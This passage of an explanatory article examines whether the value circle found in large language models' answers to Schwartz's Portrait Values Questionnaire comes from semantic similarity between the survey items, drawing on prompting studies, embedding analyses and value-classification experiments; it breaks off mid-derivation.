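# Whether the value circle in language model answers merely reflects the semantic similarity of survey items

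## The value circle and the objection from item wording

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published the theory of basic human values in 1992, and hundreds of studies have used it since. It describes what people find important and how those concerns fit together. Its central claim is that values form a circle, called the value circle or circumplex, in which adjacent values are compatible and opposite values conflict. Psychologists usually look for the circle by checking which questionnaire ratings rise and fall together. Researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models and recovered a similar circle. This could be a sign that a model holds values that compete with each other as a person's do. The objection is that the questionnaire's text may already contain the circle, since comparing the statements' meanings reproduces much of it without any respondents.

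### Schwartz's theory

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life, whereas an attitude or norm usually concerns a particular object or action. In *Basic Human Values*, he derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because social interaction and groups break down if people give in to every impulse that might hurt others. According to the theory, people everywhere recognise the same ten values but rank them differently.

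The circle reflects whether acting on one value helps or hinders acting on another. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. It also strengthens one's social position and authority, so achievement is compatible with power. Pursuing novelty undermines old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. People can still hold both values of a conflicting pair. Schwartz (2022) explains that they pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Someone can work late for a promotion on Monday and sit with a sick friend on Saturday, but must choose between them if both fall on the same evening.

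Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) compare the result to the colour circle, in which each hue shades into the next. People can pursue adjacent values in a single action but typically not opposite ones, and values become less compatible the farther apart they are around the circle. The theory fixes the order of the values but not their spacing. It doesn't fix their number either, since a continuum can be divided as finely as one likes. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into nineteen values by splitting six of the ten into narrower ones and adding humility and face (the wish to protect one's public image). A coarser division gives four higher-order values.

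| Higher-order value | Original ten values | Refined nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature); benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) | Universalism: concern, nature, tolerance; benevolence: caring, dependability; humility |
| Conservation | Conformity (restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms); tradition (respect for inherited customs); security (safety and stability) | Conformity: rules, interpersonal; tradition; security: societal, personal; face |
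| Self-enhancement | Power (control over people and resources); achievement (success by social standards) | Power: dominance, resources; achievement |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) | Self-direction: thought, action; stimulation; hedonism |

Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Three of the nineteen values lie on borders: humility between self-transcendence and conservation, face between conservation and self-enhancement, and hedonism between self-enhancement and openness to change.

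Schwartz and his co-authors give more than one reason for the order of the values. The main one is that values can conflict within a single decision. In their example, defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. They also sort values by whether the outcomes concern oneself or others, and by whether the value protects against anxiety or expresses growth. The sorting by outcomes gives the objection a basis because it is close to a description of content, and a careful reader could recover it from the definitions in the table without observing anyone's behavior.

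### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

In Schwartz's first instrument, respondents rated abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Each statement, or item, describes a person by what matters to them. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) quote "It is important to him/her to have a good time", which measures hedonism, and "It is important to him/her that his/her country is secure and stable", which measures societal security.

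Respondents rate how similar the described person is to themselves on a six-point scale. The lowest rating, 1, means no likeness at all, a 3 already means a slight likeness, and a 6 means a very strong one. Four of the six options are deliberately on the "like me" side because people tend to think it desirable to care about values, so most of the useful differences are among the favourable answers.

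The original questionnaire has 40 items and measures the ten values, and the European Social Survey uses a short form with 21. The 57-item version, whose final revision is the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of the nineteen values. Items in the older versions had two sentences. Schwartz and his co-authors cut them to one in 2012 because respondents sometimes wanted to answer the two halves differently. They also defined each value more narrowly and made its items more homogeneous, expecting the items to correlate more strongly. This is good practice in survey design, but it also means that the items that should correlate if the theory is right have similar wording.

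### From ratings to a map

The standard analysis starts with a table with one row per respondent and one column per value. The entry *v*ₖᵢ is respondent *k*'s average rating on the three items for value *i*. For language models, *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) treats each complete run through the questionnaire as one respondent.

Next comes centring. Some people rate nearly everything 5 or 6, others stay around 3, and both may have the same priorities. The analyst therefore subtracts each respondent's mean rating *m*ₖ from that respondent's scores:

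*c*ₖᵢ = *v*ₖᵢ − *m*ₖ

A centred score measures how important a value is relative to the same person's other values. Centring also makes each respondent's scores sum to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores on others.

The analyst then computes the correlation across respondents between each pair of values. A correlation near 1 means people who rate one value high also rate the other high, and a negative correlation means they rate the other low. Nineteen values make 171 pairs, too many to take in by eye.

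Multidimensional scaling (MDS) uses those correlations to place each value as a point on a flat map, with strong positive correlations putting values close together and negative ones putting them far apart. It is like drawing a map of a country from a table of distances between its towns. Two dimensions can rarely reproduce all 171 correlations exactly, so the algorithm tries to minimise the mismatch, which statisticians call stress. The method doesn't force the points into a circle, and they could also form a line or a few separate clumps.

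A map's orientation is arbitrary, so two maps with the same shape may look different because one is rotated. A Procrustes comparison rotates, reflects and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining misfit. Rozen and colleagues add up the squared distances between each value's position on the model's map and its position on the human map, so 0 means a perfect match. Schwartz and Cieciuch instead compute a congruence coefficient for each of the two dimensions. By the usual rules of thumb, a dimension counts as congruent if its coefficient is above 0.90 or 0.95, and not if it is below 0.85.

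MDS can map any kind of similarity, so it can be applied to the text of the survey items instead of people's answers. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, find it ironic that value researchers use the method to study motivation, since psychologists commonly use it to map which concepts people judge to be alike.

To do that one needs an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text in such a way that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine:

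cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A correlation is the cosine of two lists after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. Pellert and colleagues use this relationship. An item is a row of numbers in both kinds of data, with one entry per respondent in survey data and one per embedding position in embedding data. Every later step is the same for both, and the final map looks like the same kind of map.

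### Word overlap, semantic similarity and motivational compatibility

Two items can be close in three different senses, which the debate over language models often conflates. In 2012, Schwartz and his co-authors printed all 57 items of the PVQ-RR's forerunner, and some pairs from that list are close in one sense but not in another.

Word overlap depends only on the words that items share, regardless of meaning. "Protecting his public image is important to him" measures face, while "Protecting society's weak and vulnerable members is important to him" measures universalism. Both items begin with "Protecting" and end with "is important to him", yet a person could easily care about one goal and not at all about the other.

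Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, and it does not require shared words. The sentences "He thinks it is important never to be annoying to anyone" and "He always tries to be tactful and avoid irritating people" mean nearly the same thing, though they share only the words "he", "to" and "be". A good embedding should capture this similarity, which a count of shared words would miss.

Motivational compatibility is the degree to which pursuing one value helps or hinders the pursuit of another. "Being very successful is important to him" and "He wants people to do what he says" describe different wishes, and the word "successful" does not imply giving orders. In Schwartz's theory they are still neighbours on the circle, because success brings authority and authority makes further success easier.

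Survey items on the same topic can even express conflicting values. "Freedom to choose what he does is important to him" and "He believes he should always do what people in authority say" both concern who decides what a person does. A similarity measure that responds to topic may place them fairly close, though nobody can live by both at once. Coelho and colleagues give an example with single values, wealth and helpfulness. Some people might think of these as similar, perhaps because they have in mind a doctor who earns money by saving lives, and still recognise that they conflict when a beggar asks for a donation.

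These are selected cases. Across most of the questionnaire, items that are close in one of the three senses are also close in the others. Items for the same value tend to share vocabulary and meaning, and they are designed to express the same goal. Neighbouring values often overlap in content too. Tradition and conformity, for example, both involve deferring to outside expectations. Any of the three kinds of closeness could therefore produce a correlation between two such items. Even within one value, some items are closer in meaning than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch point out that the achievement items about ambition and success are closer in meaning to each other than either is to the third, which is about having one's achievements recognised.

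### The wording account and the motivational account

On the wording account, a model's answers form a circle because the model answers items of similar meaning alike. Suppose that a model, by chance or because of something in its instructions, gives a high rating to an item about obeying laws. If it then rates the remaining items by how well they fit that first answer, it will rate tradition and security high and stimulation low. Another run that starts with a high rating for excitement will produce the opposite pattern. Over a few hundred runs, the correlations will trace the circle even though no preference has influenced the answers.

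On the motivational account, the answers form a circle because something in the model trades values off against each other when it acts. Rozen and colleagues note that researchers have long explained the human circle in a related way, as the product of people's aspiration to stay consistent in their motivations. Schwartz also ties human values to feeling, but the motivational account of a model doesn't require this. It requires only that when a model's actual choices serve one value, they are less likely to serve the opposite value, and that its questionnaire answers reflect this.

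In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) raise the same question about items that measure a single value. They write that a model could score such items alike because it has a genuine disposition, or because it can recognise related items and respond consistently.

Critics can use the wording account to make a strong claim or a weaker one. The strong claim is that the answers contain nothing beyond item meaning. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the semantic similarity of items *i* and *j*, then the correlation between a model's answers to them is some function of *s*ᵢⱼ plus noise. The weaker claim is that the circle alone is no evidence of motivation, because item meaning would produce it anyway. This is a point about evidence, and one can write it as a ratio:

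P(circle | motivation and wording) / P(circle | wording alone)

If the meaning of the items makes a circle nearly certain by itself, the circle is about equally likely whether or not the model has motives, so seeing it should hardly change one's opinion about them. This would hold even if the model did have strong and conflicting motives. But if the text alone gave only a rough circle and the model's answers gave a much better one, the circle would be some evidence of motives.

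The strong claim makes three testable predictions. Semantic similarity should account for every systematic relation between a model's answers. Rewriting the items so that their wording reveals less about the values they measure should weaken the circle. The circle should also not help predict what the model does in tasks that contain nothing like a questionnaire item. The weaker claim, which doesn't cover behaviour, predicts only that the item text alone produces a good circle, without a respondent, and that anything that answers items by their meaning will produce one too.

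The motivational account predicts that when similarity of meaning and compatibility of goals differ, as with success and being obeyed, the answers will follow compatibility. It also predicts that a model forced to trade one value against another will show the same oppositions in its choices, and that making it pursue one value more will make it pursue the opposite value less, even when the tasks share no vocabulary. Schwartz's overview predicts that if a behaviour in people is most strongly associated with one value, its association with the other values should weaken steadily in both directions around the circle. The same prediction applies to models.

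Refuting the strong claim would not establish the motivational account. A pattern that semantic similarity leaves unexplained might come from a habit of using the high end of the scale, or from training that rewards socially approved answers. The word "meaning" is also loose, and the cosine between two embeddings measures it only narrowly. A competent reader of the PVQ knows much more, including that someone who always obeys authority cannot also insist on choosing freely, and that ambitious people often have little time for their friends. If all of that counts as item meaning, the wording account can explain almost any pattern of ratings, so no questionnaire result could refute it. The evidence would then have to come from choices in which the model gives something up.

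## How model answers come to form a circle

Rozen and colleagues recovered a clear circle of values from language models when they told each model which value to hold. When they gave the models only the questionnaire, the resulting maps looked little like the human one. Simple trigonometry shows how an instruction about one value can arrange all nineteen values in a circle.

### Six models and five prompts

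Rozen and colleagues gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to OpenAI's GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) revisits value prompting with newer models.

Each run showed the model all 57 items together and asked for ratings without explanations. Every model answered under five kinds of prompt, 300 times each, at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At 0 a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, and at 0.7 its answers vary somewhat. The human map came from Schwartz and Cieciuch's data on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

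The basic prompt contains only the questionnaire's instructions. The value anchor prompt adds "Answer as a person that is" and a short description of one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The demographic prompt adds a random age, gender, occupation and hobby. The generated persona prompt has the model invent a character in two or three sentences and then answer as that character. Gemini, for example, invented Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves her friends and family. The names prompt gives only a title and a surname, such as Ms. Yazzie or Mr. Duffy.

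The table shows the misfit between each model's map and the human map, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.7. Lower is better.

| Model | Basic | Value anchor | Demographic | Generated persona | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.42, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.71, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.57 |
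| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42, 0.82 | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.17 | none, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.19 |

Value anchor prompts gave misfits of 0.10 to 0.23, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 for the basic prompt. The paper also reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored maps and the human one. These correlations are probably the same result on another scale, because they almost exactly match a standard conversion of the misfit, the square root of one minus its value.

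The anchors didn't give the best result in every case. At temperature 0.7, the demographic prompt did slightly better than the anchors on Gemma 2 27B (0.15 against 0.17), the generated personas tied with them on GPT-4, and a surname alone gave 0.12 on Gemma 2 9B.

A model can reproduce the circle or fail to, whichever values it ranks highest. With anchors, the models' average rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.75 to 0.85. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for loved ones eighteenth, while people ranked them sixteenth and first, respectively.

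### The anchored score curve

To find out why anchoring worked so well, Rozen and colleagues looked at how an anchor changes the scores of the other values. They put the nineteen values in Schwartz's order around the circle. For each anchor, they lined up the scores so that the anchored value was at position zero, its neighbours were one step away, and so on, then averaged the lined-up scores over all the anchors.

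The resulting curve peaks at the anchored value, falls to its lowest point near the opposite side of the circle, and rises again on the way back. A sine wave fits it well for every model except Gemma 2 9B. A model told to be ambitious and successful therefore tends to raise its ratings for power too, and to lower them for values on the opposite side. The averaging may hide differences between anchors, since a few irregular curves can average out to a smooth one.

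The paper interprets this as a sign that language models have "a deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures". It correctly points out that no prompt told a model how to answer about all the values, and the models had to infer eighteen ratings from an instruction about one value. But they had the text of every item in their input when they did so.

### From the curve to the circle

Suppose that each value *j* sits at an angle θⱼ on the circle and the anchor sits at θₐ. A wave that peaks at the anchor is a cosine of the distance between them, so the score of value *j* under anchor *a* is

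*s*ⱼₐ = cos(θⱼ − θₐ)

Now let there be *n* anchors, at least three, evenly spaced round the circle and equally often in use. Each value's average score over the anchors is zero, because the positive and negative cosines cancel. The covariance of two values *j* and *k* is then the average of the product of their scores:

(1/*n*) Σₐ cos(θⱼ − θₐ) cos(θₖ − θₐ)

A standard identity turns each product into a sum of two terms:

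½ cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + ½ cos(θⱼ + θₖ − 2θₐ)

The anchor doesn't appear in the first term, so averaging leaves that term alone. The second term takes evenly spaced values as the anchor moves round, and these cancel. The covariance is therefore ½ cos(θⱼ − θₖ). Setting *k* equal to *j* gives a variance of ½ for every value, and dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

*r*ⱼₖ = cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

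With nineteen evenly spaced values, neighbours would be about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart would correlate at 0, and the most distant pairs at −0.99. If MDS converts each correlation *r* into the distance √(2 − 2*r*), the result is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, so the map would be a perfect circle.

Real answers are less regular than this, but most of the irregularities don't change the result. For example, models rate some values higher than others. In GPT-4's anchored runs at temperature 0, benevolence (caring) averaged 1.18 points above the mean rating and power (dominance) 2.14 below it. Adding a constant to every score for a value doesn't change its correlations with other values, so the human-like ranking and the human-like circle could have quite different causes. Random noise of equal size in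 every score shrinks all the correlations by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Unevenly spaced anchors change the spacing of the values on the map but not their order, and Schwartz's theory doesn't specify the spacing.

The curve doesn't have to be a cosine to produce a circle. If a score depends only on the distance from the anchor, the correlation between two values depends only on the distance between them. The map will look like a circle as long as one broad rise and fall outweighs any finer ripples. This may be why Gemma 2 9B has one of the best anchored maps although its curve doesn't follow the sine wave.

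The derivation doesn't involve preferences. A short program could compare the anchor's embedding with each item's embedding and convert the cosine into a rating from 1 to 6. If the similarity between the texts fell steadily with distance round Schwartz's circle, the ratings would form the circle too. Opposite values wouldn't need negative similarities. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 would be enough, because adding a constant doesn't change correlations. But the similarities must already follow the circle, and Pellert and colleagues looked for that pattern in the items themselves.

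An agent would produce the same curve if it really adopted the anchor as its goal and rated every other value by how much it helped or hindered that goal. The wording account and the motivational account therefore both predict the anchored circle, so observing it does little to favour one over the other.

### How close the anchors are to the items

Rozen and colleagues took the anchor texts from the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, which Julie Lee, Schwartz and others published in 2019. They didn't use the PVQ-RR because the prompt would then have repeated the items the model was about to rate. This rules out simple copying but not similarity of meaning, since both questionnaires put the same nineteen definitions into words, and Schwartz helped write both.

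Some of the pairs are close to paraphrases. The anchor for interpersonal conformity is "making sure you never upset or annoy others", and one item for that value describes a man who finds it important "never to annoy anyone". For self-direction of thought, the anchor is "developing your own original ideas and opinions", and one item is about forming one's views independently. This anchor and item share hardly any words, but a good embedding should place them near each other. The anchor for face begins "protecting your public image", which is almost the same wording as an item in the PVQ-RR's predecessor.

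The list has a twentieth anchor, on animal welfare, that matches none of the nineteen values. The two power anchors also seem to have swapped labels, since the text about money and possessions is labelled dominance and the text about getting others to obey is labelled resources. The two values are neighbours, so a swap would blur the anchored score curve only slightly. It wouldn't affect the maps, because the correlations don't use the anchors' labels.

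The wording account has a harder time explaining results from surnames. "Mr. Duffy" has no obvious similarity to an item about obeying laws, yet Gemma 2 9B had a misfit of 0.12 and Gemma 2 27B one of 0.19 when prompted with names alone. Similarity between the items and the prompt can't easily explain this. A looser version of the account could explain it if the model takes its first answers from chance or from some association with the surname, then rates the other items to match. The other four models had misfits of 0.28 to 0.71 with names, so the Gemma 2 pattern isn't general.

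If models mainly matched their later answers to their earlier ones, the circle might be expected to weaken when they see the items one at a time. Rozen and colleagues tested one-at-a-time presentation with the two Llama models. With anchors, the misfit was 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 and 0.10 when the items were shown together. The circle can therefore form without showing all the items at once. These figures deserve some caution, because the one-at-a-time results for three of the four prompts are identical at both temperatures, which looks like a copying error.

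### What has to vary

Survey items can correlate only if their ratings vary. In a study of people, the ratings vary because respondents differ from one another. If a single model gives the same ratings 300 times, the items have no correlations, whatever the model's values are.

This changes how to interpret the poor results for the basic prompt. Every run of that prompt puts the same question to the same model, and Rozen and colleagues found very little variance in the answers. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, some values had no variance, which made it impossible to compute the correlations. GPT-4's misfit of 0.92 may only mean that the small fluctuations between nearly identical runs have no particular pattern, so it doesn't show that the model's values lack a circular structure. If one person filled in the questionnaire 300 times in an afternoon, their slips and changes of mind might not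 form a circle either.

Value anchor prompts supply the missing variation in the pattern that the derivation requires, with anchors spread all the way round the circle. The 300 runs also use at most 40 different prompts, because there are only twenty anchor texts and two versions of the questionnaire, one with "he" and one with "she". At temperature 0, most of the runs must be near-copies of one another, so the sample is effectively smaller than 300.

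Three things can vary in studies of this kind, and a circle means something different in each.

| What varies | What a circle would describe |
|---|---|
| The persona or anchor in the prompt | How the model portrays people with different values |
| Repeated samples from one prompt | Which of the model's ratings drift together by chance |
| The model itself | Whether models that rate one value highly rate its opposite low |

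Comparing different models is closest to the human studies, because no instruction tells a respondent what to value. But a circle found this way would describe differences between models, and would not by itself show that any one model trades one value against another. The correlations may also rest on small differences, because models may mostly agree. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which tests values through choices in realistic scenarios, concludes that current models have a "highly stable and homogenized value structure".

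### Two studies with many models

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured values without a questionnaire. They collected words for values from text that language models had written and reduced 1,183 of them to 123, including equity, adventure and prudence. For each word they generated a request for advice, preferably one that posed a dilemma. The language models being studied answered all 123 requests in free text. Other language models then split the answers into short statements and scored how far each statement supported or opposed each value.

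The next step was principal component analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that capture most of the differences between respondents. It produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. A statistical model of circular data placed compatible factors near each other and risk-taking opposite rule-following. Ye and colleagues conclude that language models have a value circle of their own.

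Since the subjects never saw a questionnaire item, similar items can't have prompted similar ratings. But semantic similarity still affects the scoring. A language model scoring a cautious piece of advice will probably score it as showing prudence, order and reliability, because all three words fit the same text. The scoring model agreed with psychologists' judgments about 90 percent of the time, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because psychologists would presumably make the same connections.

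The larger problem is that 660 of the study's 693 subjects answered under an instruction to hold a value. The subjects are 33 models, each combined with 21 prompts. One prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", and the other twenty are the anchors from Rozen and colleagues, reworded for "an AI assistant that desires" the value in question. This is therefore mostly another study of anchoring, and the cosine argument applies to it as well.

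Five factors also make an easy test, because they can be arranged around a circle in only 12 ways and no theory had predicted one of them in advance. Schwartz's ten values can be arranged in 181,440 ways, and his theory predicts one. The five factors also don't fit the data especially well. They scored 0.68 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and analysts usually want at least 0.90. Schwartz's four higher-order values scored 0.56 and his ten values scored 0.23, though an embedding model had assigned the 123 words to his values.

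Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) provide the better evidence on differences between the models themselves in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, using a neutral prompt with no persona and one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance in these scores, the second 12.0 percent and the third 6.8 percent. The shares for the raw answers could be quite different.

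To interpret the first component, Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. Disagreement between the models fell by about 61 percent on a typical item. The researchers computed a score that gave most weight to the items where disagreement fell most, and it correlated at 0.86 with the component. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated 300 items for what agreeing with each one would imply about a person. Items about inner life tended to go with one end of the component and socially desirable items with the other. The component therefore seems to reflect how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and how far it gives socially desirable answers. This explanation is partial, because the students' ratings accounted for only 22.1 percent of the variation in how items related to the component.

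The 45 questionnaires include a 30-item survey of Schwartz's values, but the paper reports no test for a circle in that survey. The overall result doesn't look like a circle, because a circle needs two dimensions of about equal strength, and here the first component is almost four times as strong as the second. In the derivation above, each dimension accounts for half of the variance. The values survey alone could still contain a circle, since the overall result combines questionnaires on topics from anxiety to religion. An exploratory analysis of the values survey kept three factors, which neither confirms a circle nor rules one out.

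A model's value scores may also depend on whether it describes itself in human terms. "I seek out pleasure in life" and "I value my creativity and individuality" are among the twenty survey items on which answering as a human most reduced disagreement between models. For the pleasure item, the variance between models was about sixteen times as large under the neutral prompt as when they answered as a human. The models largely agree on what a typical person would say about pleasure, but not on whether to say it about themselves. A low hedonism score may therefore mean only that a model declines to describe itself as having pleasures, which neither the similarity of the items nor a conflict between values would explain.

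## How item text alone produces a circle

Pellert and colleagues used only the wording of the PVQ-RR items to test whether the similarities between them follow the value circle. They found a recognisable but rough version of the circle found in human responses.

### From 57 items to a map

Pellert and colleagues first ran each of the 57 items through an embedding model, which turned it into a list of numbers (4,096 for the best model). For embedding models that accept an instruction along with the text, they used the questionnaire's introduction. They embedded the male and female versions of each item separately and averaged the two lists to reduce the influence of the pronoun. This took under twenty minutes on a 2018 laptop.

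Next they averaged all 57 lists and subtracted that average from each item's list, a step they call SQuID ("Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials"). They then averaged the three lists for each value, which left nineteen lists, and computed the correlation between every pair.

Ordinal multidimensional scaling (MDS) turned the 171 correlations into a map. This method preserves the rank order of the correlations as far as possible and ignores their exact sizes. A Procrustes comparison then fitted the map to a human one, drawn from the correlations that Schwartz and Cieciuch had pooled over 49 cultural groups.

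### Why earlier studies found no opposites

In human data, opposite values correlate negatively, but raw embeddings of survey items rarely do, as Hommel and Arslan note in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*. Pellert and colleagues trace this to general features of language that all the items share. Every item in the PVQ-RR is a short English sentence about what matters to some person, so an item about obedience and an item about freedom are more like each other than either is like a recipe, and their embeddings correlate positively.

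Earlier researchers found two ways around this. Hommel and Arslan retrained their model on a collection of sentence pairs, giving contradictory pairs a negative similarity. Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata, who trained an embedding model on 200,000 pairs of personality items, dropped the sign and predicted only how strongly two items were related. Ignoring the sign works for finding questionnaires that overlap, but it doesn't work for a circle, where strong agreement and strong conflict belong at opposite ends of the map.

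Subtracting the average requires no retraining. It removes what the 57 items have in common and leaves what distinguishes them, so some correlations turn negative almost automatically. Pellert and colleagues also tried it on three personality questionnaires. On one, the International Personality Item Pool, the gap between the highest and lowest item correlation grew from 0.23 to 0.92 with their best model and from 0.14 to 1.19 with a smaller one called KaLM. KaLM has the wider range here but a much worse map of the values, so a wider range doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate one.

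### How close the map comes

With the best embedding model, the 171 correlations estimated from the text correlated with the human ones at *r* = 0.74, so a straight line explains 55 percent of the variance. Pellert and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.80. The standard formula gives this interval if the 171 pairs are independent, but they come from only nineteen values, each appearing in eighteen pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

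The congruence coefficients for the two dimensions of the map were 0.88 and 0.82. Pellert and colleagues call this fair similarity, but the range they cite for "fair" starts at 0.85, so the second coefficient is too low to qualify.

They also computed Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items for one value go together. For three items with an average correlation of *r̄*, it is roughly

α = 3*r̄* / (1 + 2*r̄*)

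The mean alpha over the nineteen values was 0.77 for the embeddings and 0.70 for people, which corresponds to average correlations between items of about 0.53 and 0.44. Lists of random numbers gave a mean alpha of −0.05. The embeddings had the higher alpha for fifteen of the nineteen values, but this doesn't make them a better measure of anyone's values, because a high alpha in embeddings only means that a value's three items are similar as text. People can care about ambition but not recognition, which lowers alpha in human data. The clearest exception to the embeddings' higher alpha is face, at 0.53 for the embeddings and 0.68 for people, who answer its three items more alike than expected from the similarity of the text.

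On the embedding map, the three kinds of universalism lie together, roughly opposite power, and self-direction lies roughly opposite conformity. Interpersonal conformity, power over resources and the two security values fall close to their positions on the map made from people's answers, but stimulation lies nearer to hedonism than it does on that map. When Pellert and colleagues replaced MDS with principal component analysis, similar clusters appeared but the circle was less clear.

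All these figures come from the best of five embedding models, and the others did considerably worse.

| Embedding model | Congruence, first dimension | Congruence, second dimension | Mean alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gemini (experimental, March 2025) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Jina v3 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| KaLM mini | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

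Reporting the model that best fits the human data makes the method look slightly better than it is. However, Linq-Embed-Mistral also scored highest among the open models on a general benchmark of semantic similarity, so a researcher could have picked it in advance. The best model is also the right one for estimating how much of the circle the text contains, since a weak embedding may miss structure that is there.

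Wulff and Mata's model, mpnet-personality, produced the least accurate map. It is the smallest of the five models and the only one whose developers trained it on people's answers to personality items. That training may have made the map less accurate, because a model that learns only how strongly items are related does not learn to keep opposites apart.

### Recognising values in other people's words

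Language models also show part of the circle when they identify values in ordinary writing. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten original values each one expressed most clearly. In one text, the writer says that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own, and the right answer is self-direction. The prompt named the values without defining them, and each model ranked its three best guesses.

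Twenty models gave usable answers. Their first choice was right 68.3 percent of the time, and the right value was among their three choices 89.2 percent of the time. Of the 6,153 wrong first choices, 50.9 percent were neighbours of the right value and 6.4 percent were its opposite.

A model that overuses certain labels could produce some of this pattern by accident. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore built a baseline for each model by shuffling the wrong labels among its errors, while keeping the number of errors on each value and the number of times each label was wrongly used. In 10,000 shuffles, neighbours accounted for 24.4 percent of errors on average and opposites for 10.8 percent. Random guessing would give similar figures, since two of the nine wrong answers are neighbours (22 percent) and one is the opposite (11 percent).

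When a model wrongly chose a value next to the right one on the circle, the right value was its second or third choice in 87.5 percent of cases, compared with 47.2 percent for other errors.

The prompt was about what the text expressed, not what the model preferred, so none of this involves self-report. A model can therefore treat neighbouring values as similar even when its own values, if it has any, play no part in the task. Chetvergov and colleagues didn't draw a map, so their result shows that neighbouring values are easy to confuse and opposite values are not, but it doesn't establish a full circle.

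Some of the confusions also run mostly one way. Models labelled 29.5 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9 percent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Distances on a circle are the same in both directions, so something else must contribute. One likely factor is the label itself, since "universalism" is a technical term. The models used it for only 5.8 percent of the texts, although it was right for 10 percent. Models confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions (18.2 and 14.5 percent), and the embedding map also places these two values too close together.

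Chetvergov and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors in 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake. They concluded that the models had shifted the meaning of the text rather than simply reacting to isolated words. For example, the models read concern for everyone as care for particular people, and obeying a rule as wanting the safety it provides. Single words may still matter in some cases, since the researchers think models confused stimulation with hedonism because signs of pleasure outweighed signs of novelty.

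People find the task hard too. Two human annotators who labelled each text independently chose the same value only 62.4 percent of the time. The recurring confusions remained when Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the 611 texts on which both annotators agreed with the reference label, so doubtful labels don't explain the confusions.

### The missing comparison with model answers

Pellert and colleagues compared the item text with people's answers, not with a model's, so they didn't test the strong claim of the wording account. The text and a model's answers may both resemble the human data without closely resembling each other.

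Suppose that the 171 correlations from a model's answers matched the human ones at 0.90. The text matches the human ones at 0.74. The match between the text and the model's answers must then lie within these limits:

0.74 × 0.90 ± √((1 − 0.74²)(1 − 0.90²))

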